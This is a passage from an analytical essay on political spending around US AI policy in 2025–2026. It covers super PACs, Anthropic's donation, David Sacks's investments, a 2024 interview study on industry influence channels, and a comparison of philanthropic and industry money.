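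Public First Action's funding is harder to trace than a super PAC's because, as a nonprofit, it doesn't have to name its donors (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The public knows about Anthropic's gift because Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had given nothing more by the end of June, so about $60 million came from other donors. Leading the Future's disclosures also have gaps. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation.

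Anthropic's $20 million is industry money and deserves the same suspicion. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the companies and executives that gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, draws on an old theory in which Baptists campaign to ban liquor sales for moral reasons and bootleggers profit from the ban. The institute argues that sincere fear about AI similarly gives established companies moral cover for rules that protect them. The theory may fit Anthropic, but it also fits nearly any alliance between believers and businesses, including the one between Leading the Future's investors and people who sincerely think regulation would hand the lead in AI to China.

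Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action can be spent only on policy education, according to The Next Web. The restriction probably doesn't limit the campaign by much, because other donors' money can then go to the advertisements.

### What the election money achieved

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, ran on stricter control of AI and lost in June. AI and technology groups spent more than $29 million for and against him, according to WYSU (2026).

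Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future and Public First's network accounted for $21.3 million of that. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) puts Leading the Future's share at over $8 million. If both figures are right, Bores's supporters probably outspent the network that opposed him. He still lost, so the result is weak evidence that industry money decides elections. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

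Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that AI super PACs were changing tactics by October in response to a backlash from both parties. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. Most Republicans backed by the super PACs lost in November, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But Democrats won both houses of Congress in the same election, so many of those Republicans would probably have lost even without any AI money.

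Advertisements can also influence politicians they don't target. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began donating because he feared politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich group was ready to attack them. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing what candidates said about AI before and after Leading the Future entered nearby races. But the political scientist David Primo told Good Morning America that groups were spending openly to persuade voters, which "might actually be democracy functioning really well." That is a good answer to a charge of bribery, but it doesn't address Eliosoff's worry, because voters can't consider arguments that candidates are too afraid to make.

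### Officials with AI investments

David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, has AI investments of his own. He led White House AI policy as a temporary "special government employee" until March 2026. In that job he helped write the administration's AI Action Plan and oversaw a national policy framework, both of which favored overriding state AI laws. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, concludes from his financial disclosure that he could gain a great deal from deregulation.

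Sacks denies any conflict of interest. In November 2025, his spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that he had followed the rules for special government employees and that the job had cost him money. The White House had given him ethics waivers. The waivers are a defense against the charge that he broke the rules, but they don't reduce his interest in the policy. By the standard Sacks applied to Anthropic, his own warnings about state laws would be suspect too. In both cases, the better question is whether the policy is good for the public.

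Sacks now co-chairs the president's science council. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of its 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments. A defender could reply that the council only advises, that people who understand AI usually have money in it, and that Schmidt sat on the same council under President Obama. Horizon's defenders make the same argument about expertise, but it is less convincing here because nearly all the council's members could gain from its advice.

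The president's holdings have also become an issue. In November 2026, Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after what its board called input from senior levels of the government. Representative Robert Garcia, a California Democrat, objected that no president "who has invested in a private company" should be involved in its board's decisions. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists this among the matters Democrats want to investigate once they control Congress in January. Several Republicans have also asked who in the government weighed in.

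### Interviews about how companies influence policy

Most evidence about industry influence is private, so *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who had seen some of it. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

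| Channel | What it means | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems officials take up | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in formal policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence through researchers and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| Status | Officials deferring to prestigious people | 7 |
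| Media capture | Influence through the press | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Far fewer worried that big companies would seek strict rules to keep out rivals, a common fear in public debate. Most also thought that US policy on general-purpose AI did not yet reflect capture, though many were uneasy about how much influence companies had.

The counts show in how many interviews a channel came up, not how well it worked. Interviewees were shown a list of channels, which probably led them to mention more than they would have unprompted. The 17 interviews took place in early 2024, so they don't cover the super PACs or the second Trump administration. Wei was a technology policy fellow at RAND, where Open Philanthropy's gifts helped pay for technology policy training. That doesn't discredit the study, but a critic who dismisses every grantee's work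 would have to dismiss this too.

Nearly every channel on the list also applies to Open Philanthropy, which wanted catastrophic risks on the agenda and paid for researchers, think tanks and a program for journalists. The interviewers asked only about companies, so the study can't show whether companies or philanthropies use these channels more effectively.

### Philanthropy and industry side by side

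| Question | Philanthropic money | Industry money | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Open Philanthropy published most grants, but more than half of Horizon's money came through donor-advised funds | Companies report lobbying totals, but many gifts to policy groups stay hidden | Industry |
| Control | Early fellowship calls favored people who shared the funder's priorities | Companies had no say over AAAS fellows, but they direct their own lobbyists | Philanthropy on fellows, industry on lobbying |
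| Effect on policy | RAND supplied text for the 2023 order | Company leaders reportedly got a 2026 order weakened | Probably industry since 2025 |
| Crowding out | No clear loss to work on present harms | A ban on state AI laws would stop rules on both concerns | Industry, if it succeeds |
| Private gain | Moskovitz held Anthropic shares until 2025, and his charity has held them since | Companies and investors profit directly | Industry |
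| Openness | Opponents never saw RAND's drafts | Lobbyists' meetings and staff trips are private, but election advertising is public | Neither |

Disclosure rules are much the same for industry and philanthropic money. A nonprofit that lobbies files the same reports as Google, and both can give through groups that hide their donors. The two sides differ mostly in what they disclose voluntarily. Open Philanthropy, for example, published grants that it could have kept quieter. Public First Action and Horizon are exceptions to this openness on the safety side.

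Philanthropy compares worst with industry on the choice of fellows, because AAAS kept the five companies out of the selection process. A company lobbyist argues for whatever the company wants, but everyone in the meeting knows that.

The best example of industry affecting policy dates from May 2026. The Revolving Door Project reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated the most advanced models. He later signed one with softer requirements. If that account is right, it is stronger evidence than the RAND case, because a stricter plan existed before they intervened and comparing the two texts would show what changed. To call it capture, a critic would also have to show that the change harmed the public.

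Critics of industry can be as careless about inferring causes as critics of Open Philanthropy. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* credits a campaign led by IBM and Meta with getting lawmakers to soften their language about AI. Its example is Representative Ted Lieu, who was once "freaked out" by advanced systems and later doubted the case for regulating them. He may just have found the evidence weak. The order of events doesn't prove that Meta changed his mind, just as it doesn't prove that a Horizon fellow wrote the GAIN AI Act.

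The row on crowding out has the least data for both kinds of money. Nobody has counted how many hours congressional offices spend on AI at the request of companies, donors or anyone else. Industry differs in that it has asked Congress to override state laws. A federal law that did so could, depending on its wording, cancel a state's rules on biased hiring software along with its rules on catastrophic risk. No donor worried about catastrophe appears to have asked for anything that would do as much damage to work on present harms.

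Industry has a larger and simpler financial interest in AI policy than the philanthropists do. A company that defeats a rule keeps the money the rule would have cost it, whereas Moskovitz has given up any personal profit from Anthropic.

Opponents can answer an election advertisement with their own, but they can't answer a briefing at Salesforce's headquarters or a draft that RAND sends to the White House. Neither industry nor philanthropy has been eager to publish that kind of advice.

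### Does profit make industry a different case?

The comparison may be unfair to donors, because a company wants money and Open Philanthropy wants to prevent a disaster, but this difference matters for only some of the questions. Profit can lead a company to act knowingly against the public interest. A donor who expects no profit has less reason to keep defending a policy after learning that it does harm. Alexander Berger changed his mind about AI as the evidence changed, and he could change it again without losing anything himself, whereas a chief executive who concluded that the company's main product was too dangerous to sell would have much to lose.

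But donors with good intentions can still be wrong, and their intentions can make them harder to resist. Officials expect a Google lobbyist to argue for Google and can discount the advice. They have less reason to discount a scientist whose salary comes from a charity. A donor who thinks billions of lives are at risk also has no profit-based limit on spending, whereas a company has little reason to spend $50 million fighting a rule that would cost it $20 million.

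Companies also compete with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on state AI laws, so a senator who listened to both would have heard opposing advice. Safety groups disagree too, but many of the best-known ones have depended on the same funder. In that one respect, philanthropic money may narrow the range of advice more than industry money does.

### Do larger industry sums excuse the donors?

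Defenders of Open Philanthropy can also point out that companies spend far more on lobbying, but whether companies spend more overall depends on what one counts. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI in 2025, more than twice Bloomberg's figure of $130 million for AI lobbying. Neither figure measures influence on policy. Much of Coefficient Giving's money paid for technical research. The lobbying total probably includes a good deal of work on other subjects, and it leaves out companies' advertising, election spending and gifts to think tanks.

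The size of the industry opposition does affect how much difference donor money makes, since a donor-funded fellow may make the advice a senator's office hears less one-sided. The argument is strongest where the two sides disagree, as they did over state AI laws. It doesn't help people who work on present harms, because both sides may outspend them.

A rival's bigger budget does not excuse secrecy either. Meta's lobbying does not justify Jeff Alstott's decision to keep his licensing plan private or Horizon's decision to leave some of its original donors unnamed. A group that presents itself as a counterweight to industry has more reason than most to disclose its funders, because lawmakers wary of company money need to know whose money they are relying on instead.
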